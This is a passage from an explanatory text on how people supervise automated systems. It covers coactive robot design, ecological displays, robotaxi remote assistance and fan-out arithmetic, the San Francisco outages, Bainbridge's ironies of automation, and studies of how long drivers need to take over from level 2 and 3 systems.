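6. Build something that meets these requirements, then check whether it has disturbed any other relationship.

Johnson and colleagues illustrate the fifth step with an earlier robot by Terrence Fong. The robot could steer around obstacles but could not always determine whether it could drive through one. A person could judge this from a picture. To help, the person had to see the obstacle (observability), know that the robot would ask before going on (predictability) and be able to change what the robot did by answering (directability). Fong met all three requirements with a handheld computer that showed the picture and a yes-or-no question. If nobody answered in time, the robot made the decision itself.

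### Picking up a hose

Johnson and colleagues used the method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot over a link with a delay of at least half a second. In one task, the robot had to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn a valve. This simplified table for picking up the hose follows their account:

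| Part of the task | Robot | Operator | What the design must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the hose | Cannot | Can do it easily from video | **Observe:** operator sees the video. **Direct:** operator tells the robot where the hose is |
| Step towards it without falling | Must do it alone | Can hardly help with balance because of the delay | **Predict:** operator can rely on the robot's walking |
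| Position the hand | Not fully reliable | Not fully reliable | **Observe and predict:** operator sees where the arm can reach before it moves. **Direct:** either can make the movement, and the operator can correct it |
| Check the grip | Cannot | Can, with a view around the hand | **Observe:** operator sees the hand from several sides. **Direct:** operator can make the robot try again |

The table helped the team decide where to spend its nine months of preparation. The operator could do little to keep the robot upright, so the team put a lot of work into walking. It wrote no software to recognise the hose, because the operator would always be more reliable. Instead, the operator showed the robot where the hose was by dragging a virtual hose onto the real one in a three-dimensional model of the scene. If the robot's estimate of its own position drifted, the virtual hose visibly drifted too,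 and the operator could drag it back. The operator made 34 such corrections in the five hose runs.

The method proved most useful when the team tried to automate more. They recorded a successful grasp as a script and had the robot replay it. This often failed, because the robot could not check its own grip and the script gave the operator no chance to do so. The team then let the operator preview each action and step through the script, but the operator still had to start again after any failure. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

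Over the five runs, the team used 50 scripts and let only half of them run without intervention. Eight scripts failed, and the operator recovered each time. The operator gave 99% of arm commands by moving a virtual arm, which turned red if the real arm could not reach the chosen position. The other 1% controlled individual joints. According to Johnson and colleagues, three of the five runs would have failed without the option to control joints individually.

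The team finished first of 26, with 52 points out of 60, while the runner-up scored 39. It won with a design that relied on the operator, even though DARPA had limited the amount of data teams could send in order to encourage autonomy. But the result does not isolate the effect of coactive design, because the teams also differed in programming skill, operators and walking software, and no comparable team built the same robot system by another method. The winning robot fell 12 times, as often as the runner-up's, so the team's lead over the runner-up did not come from falling less.

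### Showing the limits of the process

A table of tasks helps only with work the designer thought of. Ecological interface design, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen proposed around 1990, is intended for events that nobody foresaw. Since designers cannot list every fault in a plant, the display shows constraints that hold during all of them, such as the conservation of mass and energy. An operator can then see when readings don't fit these constraints, even without an alarm or a procedure for that fault.

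The designer first describes the plant at several levels, from its purpose down to its equipment. A boiler's purpose is to deliver steam. The levels below that describe its balances of mass and energy, then functions such as pumping and heating, and finally the individual pumps and valves. An operator can move down the levels to see how the plant achieves something, or up to see why a part matters.

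The leaking boiler shows how this works. Measured by weight,

change in stored water = water in − steam out.

Suppose 10 kilograms of water flow into the boiler each second and 8 kilograms of steam flow out. The boiler should gain 2 kilograms a second. If the automatic controller is holding the level steady, 2 kilograms a second must be escaping somewhere. An ordinary panel may show all three readings in different places, so the operator has to do the arithmetic. An ecological display might draw the inflow and outflow as two bars and join their ends with a line. A sloping line means that the level should be changing, so if the level is steady, the operator can see at a glance that water is escaping.

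A faulty flow meter would produce the same picture. The display shows that the readings cannot all be right, but the operator still has to find out whether the pipe or the meter is at fault. The method also needs constraints that designers can write down and measure. Physical laws provide these for a boiler, but the constraints on a crowd of pedestrians are harder to specify.

Klaus Christoffersen, Christopher Hunter and Kim Vicente tested the idea in an experiment published in 1996. A small group of people ran a simulated plant with two water reservoirs almost every day for six months. Some had an ordinary display of the equipment's condition, while others had an ecological display that also showed the balances of mass and energy. The two groups were about equally fast on average during normal operation. But people with the ordinary display occasionally took about twice as long as usual,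 even after five and a half months of practice, while those with the ecological display were more consistent. Consistency matters in a plant where one very slow response can do more harm than many slightly slow ones. However, because the ecological display contained more information, the benefit may have come partly from the extra data and not from how the display presented it.

### High automation with high human control

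The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) objects that on the 1978 scale a designer can add automation only by reducing human control. He treats the two as independent and urges designers to aim for high levels of both.

A phone camera, for example, is highly automated. It sets the focus and exposure and steadies the picture. The photographer still chooses the subject and the moment, previews the result on the screen, and can tap to change the focus or delete the picture. Someone with a fully manual camera controls more settings but may have less control over how the picture turns out.

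A sceptic could object that the camera achieves this by dividing the work. The photographer controls the composition and the camera controls the exposure, which the four-stage model could describe by giving each function its own level. The two dimensions are harder to separate when the person and the machine issue conflicting commands for a single action and there is no time to resolve the conflict. If a car starts to brake while the driver is trying to accelerate, the designer has to decide which command prevails. An airbag has to inflate before anyone could approve it, so more automation leaves the person with less control over that action.

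Shneiderman's scheme is therefore more useful for a whole product than for one urgent decision. Designers can use it to see that previews, adjustable settings and an undo button can add control without removing automation. These features still have to work in practice. For example, a stop button gives little control to an operator who cannot tell when to press it.

Supporters of closer cooperation also disagree about whether a machine should be a partner. Johnson and colleagues want robots to act as teammates, while Shneiderman has warned that thinking of AI as a teammate may weaken human control. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, seeks a compromise by extending joint cognitive systems to AI. Xu describes both the person and the AI as agents with situation awareness, but gives the person leadership and final authority. In terms of coactive design, each can direct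 the other, but only the person can overrule. To use that authority, the person still needs enough information to notice a disagreement.

### What these methods cost and how well researchers have tested them

Coactive design takes a lot of analysis. Suppose a task has 20 parts and each part requires three capacities, which makes 60 rows in the table. With one person and one robot, the designer has to rate each of them as performer and as supporter, so each row needs four ratings. In general,

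number of ratings = rows × (team members)².

That makes 240 ratings for a team of two and 540 for a team of three. The designer also has to revise them as the system develops, because each new display or piece of software may change what someone can do. Supporting several ways to do a job adds more work, since engineers must build and test options that operators may use for only 1% of commands. Ecological interface design requires a detailed model of the process and enough sensors to measure its constraints.

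Some of this work makes up for the time it takes. Johnson and colleagues say they saved time by not attempting full autonomy, and a table may reveal a missing display before anyone has built the robot. But designers must still choose the mechanisms, and Johnson and colleagues expect that choice to remain more of an art than a science.

The evidence is uneven. Ecological displays are the easiest of these approaches to test, because researchers can give similar people different displays of the same simulated plant. To test coactive design fairly, researchers would have to give similar teams the same robot and deadline and vary only the design method. Comparing two methods with 20 teams, each working for nine months, would yield only ten results per method.

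## The view that people should handle only the exceptions

Terrence Fong's robot drove itself and sent a person a question only when it could not determine whether an obstacle was passable. Companies that run driverless taxis, lorries and delivery robots now build services around such requests. They want the machine to work alone until it meets a situation it cannot resolve, then bring itself to a safe state and call a person.

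One reason to have people handle only the exceptions is that they are bad at watching automated systems, as they were in the flight simulation by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy. Someone who watches a car that needs help once a day has even less to keep them alert. If designers cannot count on the watcher to notice a problem, the machine has to detect it. A person who responds to machines' requests for help has a definite job each time and can help other machines in between. This arrangement also makes commercial sense, because a taxi company saves little by replacing each driver with someone who watches one car from an office.

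### Driving, assisting and monitoring from a distance

People often call all of this work "remote operation", but it includes jobs with very different powers:

| Job | What the person can command | Delay it can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| Remote driving | Steering, braking and acceleration | A fraction of a second |
| Remote assistance | Advice, a suggested path or approval of a plan, which the vehicle then carries out | Seconds or minutes, if the vehicle can wait safely |
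| Fleet monitoring | How many vehicles run, where they go and when the service pauses | Usually minutes |

A remote driver closes the control loop over a radio link, so delay causes the same trouble as it did for the operators of remote arms at MIT. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven US companies, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about four metres in that time.

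Tesla lets its staff drive a robotaxi remotely as a last resort. Tesla told the senator in its letter that staff can take control only when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 miles per hour (16 kilometres per hour). At 10 miles per hour, the car travels 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds. Waymo, which runs the largest US robotaxi service, has a tool for prompting a stopped car to creep onto the hard shoulder of a fast road, but had not used it outside training as of February 2026.

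In remote assistance, the vehicle keeps control throughout. In an example from Motional's letter, a robotaxi meets unusual traffic controls where it is about to pick someone up. The car stops and sends a remote human assistant a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The assistant approves the plan or suggests another, such as changing lanes twice to get round a blockage. The car then checks its surroundings again and moves only if it calculates that the manoeuvre is safe.

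A short transmission delay matters much less because the car is standing still. Waymo's letter gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for its centres in the Philippines. The average time from a request to an answer is "a matter of seconds". The extra tenth of a second from abroad, which the senator's office objects to, adds little to an answer that takes several seconds.

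The office's concern about training and local knowledge is more serious, because fast advice can still be wrong. All seven companies said their vehicles would reject dangerous advice. But the office cites a US National Transportation Safety Board finding that a Waymo passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. A car can check that its path is clear and still drive illegally. The office did not establish whether the assistant held a US driving licence, which Waymo does not require of its staff in the Philippines.

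Fleet monitoring covers the whole service. Zoox, another robotaxi company, tracks how busy its assistants are and offers fewer rides when they have too much to do, so its staff supervise the demand for help as well as responding to it.

### How many machines one person can look after

A company that relies on requests needs to know its fan-out, or how many machines one person can serve. The computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich worked this out in 2003 from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a machine runs acceptably by itself, and interaction time is how long a person then spends helping it. The formula is

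fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time.

Suppose a delivery robot runs for 570 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of help. Each cycle lasts 600 seconds, so one operator can serve 600 ÷ 30 = 20 robots. After helping the first robot, the operator spends 19 × 30 = 570 seconds on the others and returns just as the first needs help again.

This arrangement works only if the robots' requests never overlap. If all 20 call at once, the last one waits 9 minutes 30 seconds, and the average wait is 4 minutes 45 seconds. Twenty is therefore the most that one person could serve under ideal timing, and a company that staffs for it has no spare operator when requests coincide.

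Requests bunch together even when nothing connects them. A standard queueing model assumes that running times and helping times vary randomly around their averages. With the same averages of 570 and 30 seconds, it gives these results for one operator:

| Robots | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait before help begins |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48% | 21 seconds |
| 20 | 87% | 93 seconds |

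Halving the number of robots cuts the average wait by more than three-quarters, but leaves the operator idle about half the time. That spare time allows the operator to answer quickly. Companies can reduce the idle time by pooling their operators, so that any free person takes the next request. Waymo does this, but sends each request only to someone certified for that type, so fewer people can take the difficult ones.

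Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell extended the calculation in 2008 to drones whose operators had to divide their attention. They added the time a vehicle waits in a queue and the time it waits because the operator has lost track of its situation, both of which can be long. If the operator in the example needs another 30 seconds to understand each scene before helping, each request takes a minute, and fan-out falls from 20 to 630 ÷ 60 = 10.5. A display that quickly shows why a robot has stopped could therefore help as much as a robot that stops half as often.

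Measured fan-out has often been low. In a search-and-rescue task in *Plan or not* (2014), fan-out was 2.30 for robots that could plan and 1.66 for robots that could not. Those figures imply that each robot took up about 43% of a person's time with planning and 60% without it. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes an earlier study by Olsen and Wood in which people sent simulated robots to search an area. The benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight, although Olsen and Wood expected this number to depend heavily on the task.

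Sharing a person's attention can also make each robot perform worse. In *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019), a person helped robots push objects around in cluttered scenes. Guiding four robots at once reduced the maximum operator time for 20 scenes from 100 minutes to 25, but the robots took slightly longer to plan and succeeded less often. Fan-out counts only how many machines a person can keep going, so a designer also has to measure how well the machines perform.

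### How companies staff their fleets

The letters to Senator Markey, from February and March 2026, describe what remote staff may do and what happens without them:

| Service | What remote staff can do | Staff on duty | If help does not arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo robotaxis | Answer questions and suggest paths | About 70 for more than 3,000 cars | The car continues by itself or looks for a place to pull over |
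| Tesla robotaxis | Advise, change the path and, rarely, drive slowly | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Zoox robotaxis | Assess the scene and suggest paths | Not disclosed | The car can pull over by itself |
| Motional robotaxis | Approve or suggest plans | Not disclosed | The car stays stopped, and field staff may go to it |
| Aurora lorries | Give information and advice | Not disclosed | The lorry makes a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the motorway |

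Waymo's figures of 3,000 cars and 70 assistants work out at about 43 cars per assistant. Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles, according to Human Progress, but have since relaxed the rule. Waymo's fan-out is not 43, because some cars will be charging or parked at any time, and some requests only concern whether a car is clean. If every request took 30 seconds, 70 assistants working without a break could help each car once every 21 minutes, though the cars may need help far less often.

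Nobody outside the companies can work out how far below, because all seven refused to tell the senator's office how often their vehicles need help. Waymo argues that a raw count would mislead, since its cars settle the vast majority of their requests before anyone answers. That objection is fair, but Waymo could show how much its service depends on people by publishing how often a car has to wait for an answer, and for how long.

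Driverless lorries face a different version of the problem because they spend much of their time at motorway speed. Aurora gives its remote assistants no way to steer or brake, and requires its lorries to stay safe if nobody answers. Its assistants work 12-hour shifts with breaks. At May Mobility, which runs driverless passenger vehicles, shifts last under eight hours and include a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Neither company has published evidence on which schedule keeps assistants more alert. In August 2026, another lorry company, Bot Auto, committed to using US-based remote assistants (Guthrie, 2026).

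Delivery robots in Seoul show how staffing can change as a service develops. Woowa Brothers, which owns the Korean delivery platform Baemin, started with four robots in February 2025 and now has more than 20. According to company figures reported in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026), one operator used to oversee two or three robots and can now oversee more than 20, and interventions per delivery have dropped to about one-eighth of the initial level. *배민, 로봇 '딜리' 상용화 2년차…라이더 파트너로 키운다* (변, 2026) reports that operators at first had to watch the robots on screen continuously, and that the number of robots per operator passed ten in April 2026.

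These figures are close to what the fan-out formula predicts. If each request takes as long as before but comes one-eighth as often, one person can serve eight times as many robots, which would raise the number per person from 2.5 to 20. The match may be partly luck, because the company also stopped asking operators to watch the robots and now sends them a task only when a robot needs help. That change probably accounts for some of the increase.

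Despite the headline, 99.2% is the share of distance travelled without human help. The other 0.8% is eight metres of a one-kilometre trip, so the figure could be the same even if every trip needed a little help. It also leaves out waiting time, such as five minutes a robot spends at a kerb until an operator answers. And since one operator can now oversee roughly the whole fleet, the company has not yet shown that the ratio of robots to operators would hold if several operators shared a much larger fleet.

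Some of the work also falls on people who aren't included in any staffing ratio. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026) describes another site in Seoul, where two to five robots usually ran at a time and a company employee monitored them remotely. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026), based on more than 120 hours of fieldwork in the city, uses the term "involuntary contributors" for the delivery riders, cleaners and building managers who regularly share space with the robots. If they make way for a stuck robot or move an obstacle, the remote operator has one fewer request to answer.

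### When every machine calls at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. At dark signals, Waymo's cars take turns with other drivers, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But requests for confirmation rose so sharply that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

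City officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. At a hearing, Waymo told the county transportation authority (SFCTA) and other agencies that the surge in requests had also delayed the hotline. The surge therefore disrupted both the reporting of stuck cars and the process for freeing them.

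A small excess of requests can create a long queue. Suppose 70 assistants each take 30 seconds per request, so together they answer 140 a minute. If cars start sending 200 a minute, the backlog grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one waits more than four minutes. The assistants work as fast as before, but their answers now arrive too late to keep traffic moving.

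One request for help can also lead to another. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. A stopped car can make the car behind it ask for help, and answering the second car first achieves nothing. Smith suggests that poor methods of sorting and assigning requests may have caused longer delays than the staff shortage alone would have caused. If so, assistants would need to see the whole jam and free the cars in the right order, which is closer to monitoring a fleet than to answering separate questions.

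Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the outage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. Each request may have made a single crossing safer, but together they overloaded the people answering them. The company has since given its cars more information about power cuts so they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue of requests, but it also gives assistants fewer chances to catch a car's mistake.

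The fix for dark signals did not prevent trouble on 4 July 2026, when dozens of Waymos got stuck in heavy traffic after fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge. They were in the Presidio, a large park beside the bridge. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that some ran out of power and had to be towed. Many people nearby also lost phone service. San Francisco's mayor wrote that cars had stopped in traffic lanes and brought traffic to a standstill, while Waymo said extreme congestion had disrupted several of its vehicles. Both may be right, because the crowds and closed bridge would have caused jams without any robotaxis, and stationary cars would have made them worse.

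Koopman told ABC7 that Waymo has only a few dozen assistants, so they could not free 100 cars at once. A company can estimate the staff it needs for such an event:

assistants = stuck vehicles × time to help each ÷ longest acceptable delay.

If 100 cars each need 30 seconds of an assistant's time and the company wants them all moving within two minutes, it needs 100 × 30 ÷ 120 = 25 assistants. If each car takes five minutes and the company accepts a delay of ten minutes, it needs 50. These calculations assume that the cars can contact the assistants and have somewhere to go. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that mobile networks failed as well as traffic lights in the December outage. In a solid jam, an assistant cannot find a clear path for a car even with a perfect connection.

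The average number of requests on ordinary days is therefore a poor guide to the staff or backup a fleet needs in an emergency. In *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (Insurance Journal, 2025), Cummings, who had studied drone operators' waiting times, said the outage showed the need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance.

### The hardest cases and the safe stop

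As engineers automate the easy exceptions, people may be left with the hardest ones. At Motional, unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of requests for help in 2022, but better lane changing has cut that share to about 6%. This drop does not show that the remaining requests are harder, but assistants now have less routine work to practise on. They also join each scene without having seen what led up to it. Tesla's staff drive only when everything else has failed, so they also get little practice in live traffic.

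Supporters reply that a hard question is much less dangerous when the machine has stopped safely, because the person has time to think. A driver inside a car may have only seconds to take over, but a remote assistant helping a parked car can look at its cameras, ask a colleague and send someone to the scene.

Having people answer only the machine's requests works only if the machine recognises that it needs help. On 4 July, a Waymo carrying passengers drove over a lit firework. Staff who wait for requests cannot protect passengers from a hazard that the car doesn't recognise, unless the passengers or someone else calls. Designers who choose this arrangement therefore give up the chance that someone monitoring the car will notice a failure it doesn't report. That chance may be small, but the case for answering only requests is still strongest where engineers have good evidence that the machine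 detects its own limits.

The stopping place also has to be safe. A minimal risk condition is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Smith argues that a car should not count as having reached this condition if it pauses in a live traffic lane in a way that a human driver would not. Such a car might then belong at SAE level 3, which relies on a person to take over, instead of level 4. On a motorway, stopping in a lane can cause the crash that the stop was meant to prevent. In a city, the car may block a fire engine. *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (Axios, 2026) reports that Waymo told California's regulator this happened in a "small number of instances" during the December outage.

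Even a good stopping place can become dangerous. A flood or wildfire can reach a car parked beside a road, and hundreds of parked cars could block an evacuation. A car that waits too long can also lose power, as the cars in the Presidio did. Designers therefore need a way to move a stopped vehicle when assistants are busy or out of contact. San Francisco officials and Waymo agree that the company has relied too much on firefighters and police officers to do this.

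Sometimes a car stops because of the same danger its passenger needs to escape. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, describes how two vandals attacked a Waymo in San Francisco in May 2026 with its passenger, Sherman Watson, inside. As they smashed the windscreen, Watson spent about ten minutes unable to sound the horn or get customer service to move the car. Staying still is normally right when people are close to a car, but here it kept the passenger within the attackers' reach. If designers let a remote assistant order the car to leave, they also have to decide how close it may pass to the people around it.

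## Can people monitor automation and take over in time?

A remote assistant helping a parked car has time to think, but the driver of an SAE level 2 car may have only seconds to notice a failure and correct it. Monitor-and-intervene designs work only if people can do this reliably, even after months without a failure.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The best-known argument that they often cannot comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote mainly about process plants. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating a process may add to the problems with human operators that designers hoped to remove. The argument has five steps:

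1. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, which usually means watching the system and taking over when it fails.
2. The operator gets out of practice. A skilled operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while an unpractised one overshoots and makes it swing around the target. It is then hard to tell whether the swings come from the fault or from the operator's own corrections.
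3. The operator also knows less about the current state of the plant. Manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an alarm allows no such preparation.
4. Watching is itself a job that people do badly. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it.
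5. The operator has to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when the job requires more skill than usual and leaves less room for other work.

Making the automation more reliable doesn't solve this, because the operator then gets even less practice. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

The obvious ways to help operators monitor automation have problems. An alarm can monitor the process, but somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers can make operators write down readings every hour, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. If a computer makes decisions faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the operator can't check each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

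A good controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it, as with the leaking boiler. In 1985, the autopilot of a China Airlines Boeing 747 hid the effects of a failed engine until the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet. The crew regained control just in time.

Bainbridge's paper is mostly reasoning, with few measurements. Experiments on its claims about attention and practice have produced less uniform results than one would expect from the argument.

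### Detecting a failure while controlling or watching

Kessel and Wickens (1982) compared monitoring a system with controlling it in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*. Eighteen students either used a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target or watched an autopilot do it. About five times in each two-and-a-half-minute trial, the computer made the cursor respond more sluggishly to the controls. The students had to pull a trigger when they noticed the change.

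*The Internal Model*, an earlier paper by Kessel and Wickens on the same experiment, describes how they separated the effects of practice. One group controlled the cursor for three days and then monitored for three, a second group did the reverse, and a third monitored throughout. Controllers detected the changes faster and more accurately than monitors. People who had first controlled the cursor also became better monitors than people who had only monitored. Practice at monitoring gave new controllers a small advantage on their first day of testing, but it was gone by the second.

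These results support Bainbridge's worry about later generations of operators, who would never have run the plant by hand. The reason for the difference is less clear. Kessel and Wickens thought controllers could feel their own hands adapting to the change. But *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of this research, reports that they later removed the joystick's resistance and found that people detected failures just as well.

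In other experiments, people detected failures better when monitoring than when controlling by hand. Gawron describes one by Ephrath and Curry in which 15 professional pilots landed a simulated aircraft with no visibility. The pilots controlled its sideways movement, its vertical path, both or neither, and the autopilot controlled any axis they did not. They missed failures only on axes they were flying by hand.

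The result may also depend on whether speed or accuracy matters more. In *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*, Wickens and Kessel (1977) tested five student pilots on an earlier version of the cursor task. With no other task to do, the pilots caught about 69% of the changes when monitoring and 48% when controlling, but they also raised slightly more false alarms when monitoring. Allowing for the false alarms, Wickens and Kessel judged the pilots only slightly more accurate when monitoring, and considerably slower.

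William Rouse suggested a way to reconcile these findings. Controlling helps if the controls give direct clues to the failure and the person has attention to spare for them. Otherwise it only adds work. This would explain why students following a cursor did better as controllers, while pilots busy with a blind landing did better as monitors.

How the automation fails matters at least as much. Gawron reports the range of response times when Beringer and Harris gave 24 pilots four kinds of malfunction in a simulator:

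| Malfunction | Fastest response | Slowest response |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft suddenly rolls | 1.1 seconds | 4.9 seconds |
| Nose suddenly pitches down | 3.6 seconds | 15.8 seconds |
| Nose slowly drifts up or down | 0.3 seconds | 74 seconds |
| Attitude indicator slowly drifts | 13 seconds | 263 seconds |

A pilot who is a good backup for a violent failure can therefore be a poor one for a gradual failure. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should be designed to fail obviously.

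### Watching a system that usually works

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, measured the effect of complacency on 24 adults in a flight simulation like the one that researchers later used to test ten-minute returns to manual control. While steering and managing fuel by hand, the participants had to catch any gauge malfunction that the computer missed. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions, and the groups differed in how many the computer caught:

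- For one group the computer's reliability stayed constant. Half of them had a computer that caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block, and half had one that caught nine.
- For the other group it alternated between 14 and nine from block to block.

Both groups therefore had the same average number of failures to catch. The people whose computer varied in reliability soon detected more than 80% of them, while those whose computer was consistent did much worse throughout. When the experimenters switched the computer off for the last 20 minutes, the second group improved but still did not catch up. Surprisingly, it made no difference whether the constant reliability was high or low. People seem to have formed an opinion of the computer early and stopped revising it. However, Gawron cites another experiment in which people detected fewer failures when the automation was more reliable.

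Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave a fuller account in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, which reported two experiments with 40 people in all. The gap between the groups appeared after about 20 minutes. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whatever the automation's reliability. This limits how much "complacency" can explain. The experimenters had told participants in the 1992 study to focus on steering and fuel, so someone who rarely looked at the gauges may have been following instructions. The finding about monitoring alone is also a problem for designers who justify automation by the other work it frees people to do.

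Professional experience only partly improves monitoring. In related experiments that Gawron summarises, participants detected 70% of engine malfunctions when they did the engine task by hand, but under 40% when they monitored an automated system doing it. Pilots who monitored the system detected under 60%. All these experiments had several failures an hour, whereas a driver may go months without one.

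### Deciding what to do after an aid fails

Someone who notices a failure still has to work out what to do. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied this in 1995 using a computer aid for choosing driving routes. Participants chose routes by themselves or with different amounts of help, and then the aid failed. People who had relied on full automation took longer to make their next decision than people who had been deciding for themselves.

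They had perceived the facts about as well as the others but understood less of what those facts meant. Endsley and Kiris attributed this to passive processing, because the participants had been reading the aid's conclusions instead of working them out. A display that shows all the right data may therefore not be enough to prepare someone to take over. (The next section compares the intermediate amounts of help.)

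Kaber and Endsley conclude in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* that this loss of awareness and the other effects of being out of the loop do more harm during failures than in normal operation. So a company that judges its operators by how they perform when nothing has failed can easily miss the problem.

### How long a driver needs

Researchers usually measure takeover time from when a level 3 car signals the driver to take over until the driver touches the wheel, steers or brakes. In 2019, Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies of takeover. Average times ranged from about 0.7 to 20 seconds across experimental conditions, with an overall mean of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers took over sooner in urgent situations, and later if they were holding a phone or looking at something else.

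A designer cannot allow only 2.7 seconds, because half or more of the drivers in some conditions would need longer, and the slowest drivers matter most. In a 2017 study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers who could take back control in their own time took from about 2 to 26 seconds. Drivers in Zhang and colleagues' review were also faster if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, whereas a driver on a real road may not have had one for a year.

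Drivers who have put a hand back on the wheel have not necessarily regained control. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers in a simulator needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. In 2013, Christian Gold and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Drivers with five seconds decided sooner but generally made worse decisions, so a short takeover time may show only that the driver was rushed.

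A time budget makes the problem concrete. A car on a motorway at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour) covers 210 metres in seven seconds. Suppose that it warns the driver seven seconds before it would reach a stopped lorry, and that the driver has been reading a message. The times here are illustrative:

| Step | Time | Distance covered | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the warning and look up | 1 second | 30 metres | 180 metres |
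| Understand that the lorry is not moving | 2 seconds | 60 metres | 120 metres |
| Decide to brake, not swerve | 1 second | 30 metres | 90 metres |
| Act, by moving a foot to the brake and pressing it | 1 second | 30 metres | 60 metres |

The last step is to stabilise the car, in this case by stopping it. The distance the driver needs in total is

speed × response time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration).

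With hard braking at 7 metres per second squared, this comes to 30 × 5 + 900 ÷ 14, or about 214 metres. The car hits the lorry at about 28 kilometres per hour. If the driver had understood the scene one second sooner, the car would have stopped with 26 metres to spare. A driver who swerved would need less distance but would have to check the next lane and then steady the car, a skill that Merat's drivers took more than half a minute to recover.

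At level 2 the car may give no warning, so the driver can start to respond only when they happen to look at the road. At 108 km/h, a two-second glance at a phone takes 60 metres from the distance they have left to respond.

People can sometimes resume a task easily. In another experiment in their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had people hand one of three tasks to a computer for ten minutes and then take it back, four times in all. They found no lasting loss of performance after people resumed the task, but the returns were scheduled and nothing had gone wrong.

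### What drivers do under partial automation

The time budget for taking over depends on where drivers are looking when a problem arises. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies (1,482 participants) that compared level 2 automation with manual driving, 19 on real roads and 22 in simulators.

The clearest finding was that drivers looked less at the road and more at other things when the automation was on, by about half a standard deviation. The direction was the same for glances at the instrument panel and at everything else off the road. Vasta and Biondi found no sign that journals had favoured studies with this result.

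Overall, workload did not differ with and without automation, which does not fit well with the idea that drivers' minds wander because supervising is easy. Results also varied by measure. Reaction-time tests suggested slightly more workload under automation, physiological signals showed no difference, and drivers rated their workload lower under automation, but not significantly so. The reaction times are also ambiguous, because a driver may respond slowly from being either overloaded or drowsy.

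On average, drivers did more side activities, such as texting, under automation, but the evidence is weaker than that average suggests. The average depended on three simulator samples with a large effect. The seven samples from real roads showed no significant difference, and there were signs of publication bias. Drivers in a simulator know that a crash cannot hurt them, which may explain why the simulator and road results differ.

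The road studies may overstate how careful drivers are, because a researcher sat in the car in nearly all the experiments. Some of the longer studies suggest that habits may change with time. In one, ten drivers followed for four weeks did no more side activities overall with the automation on, but they handled their phones more in the later part of their driving. In another study, only drivers already used to such systems did more side activities with the automation on.

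It is a concern that drivers look away more when using partial automation, because the system's safety depends on them watching. Looking away does not always lead to a crash, though, and partial automation may prevent some crashes that distracted drivers would otherwise have.

### The crash in Tempe

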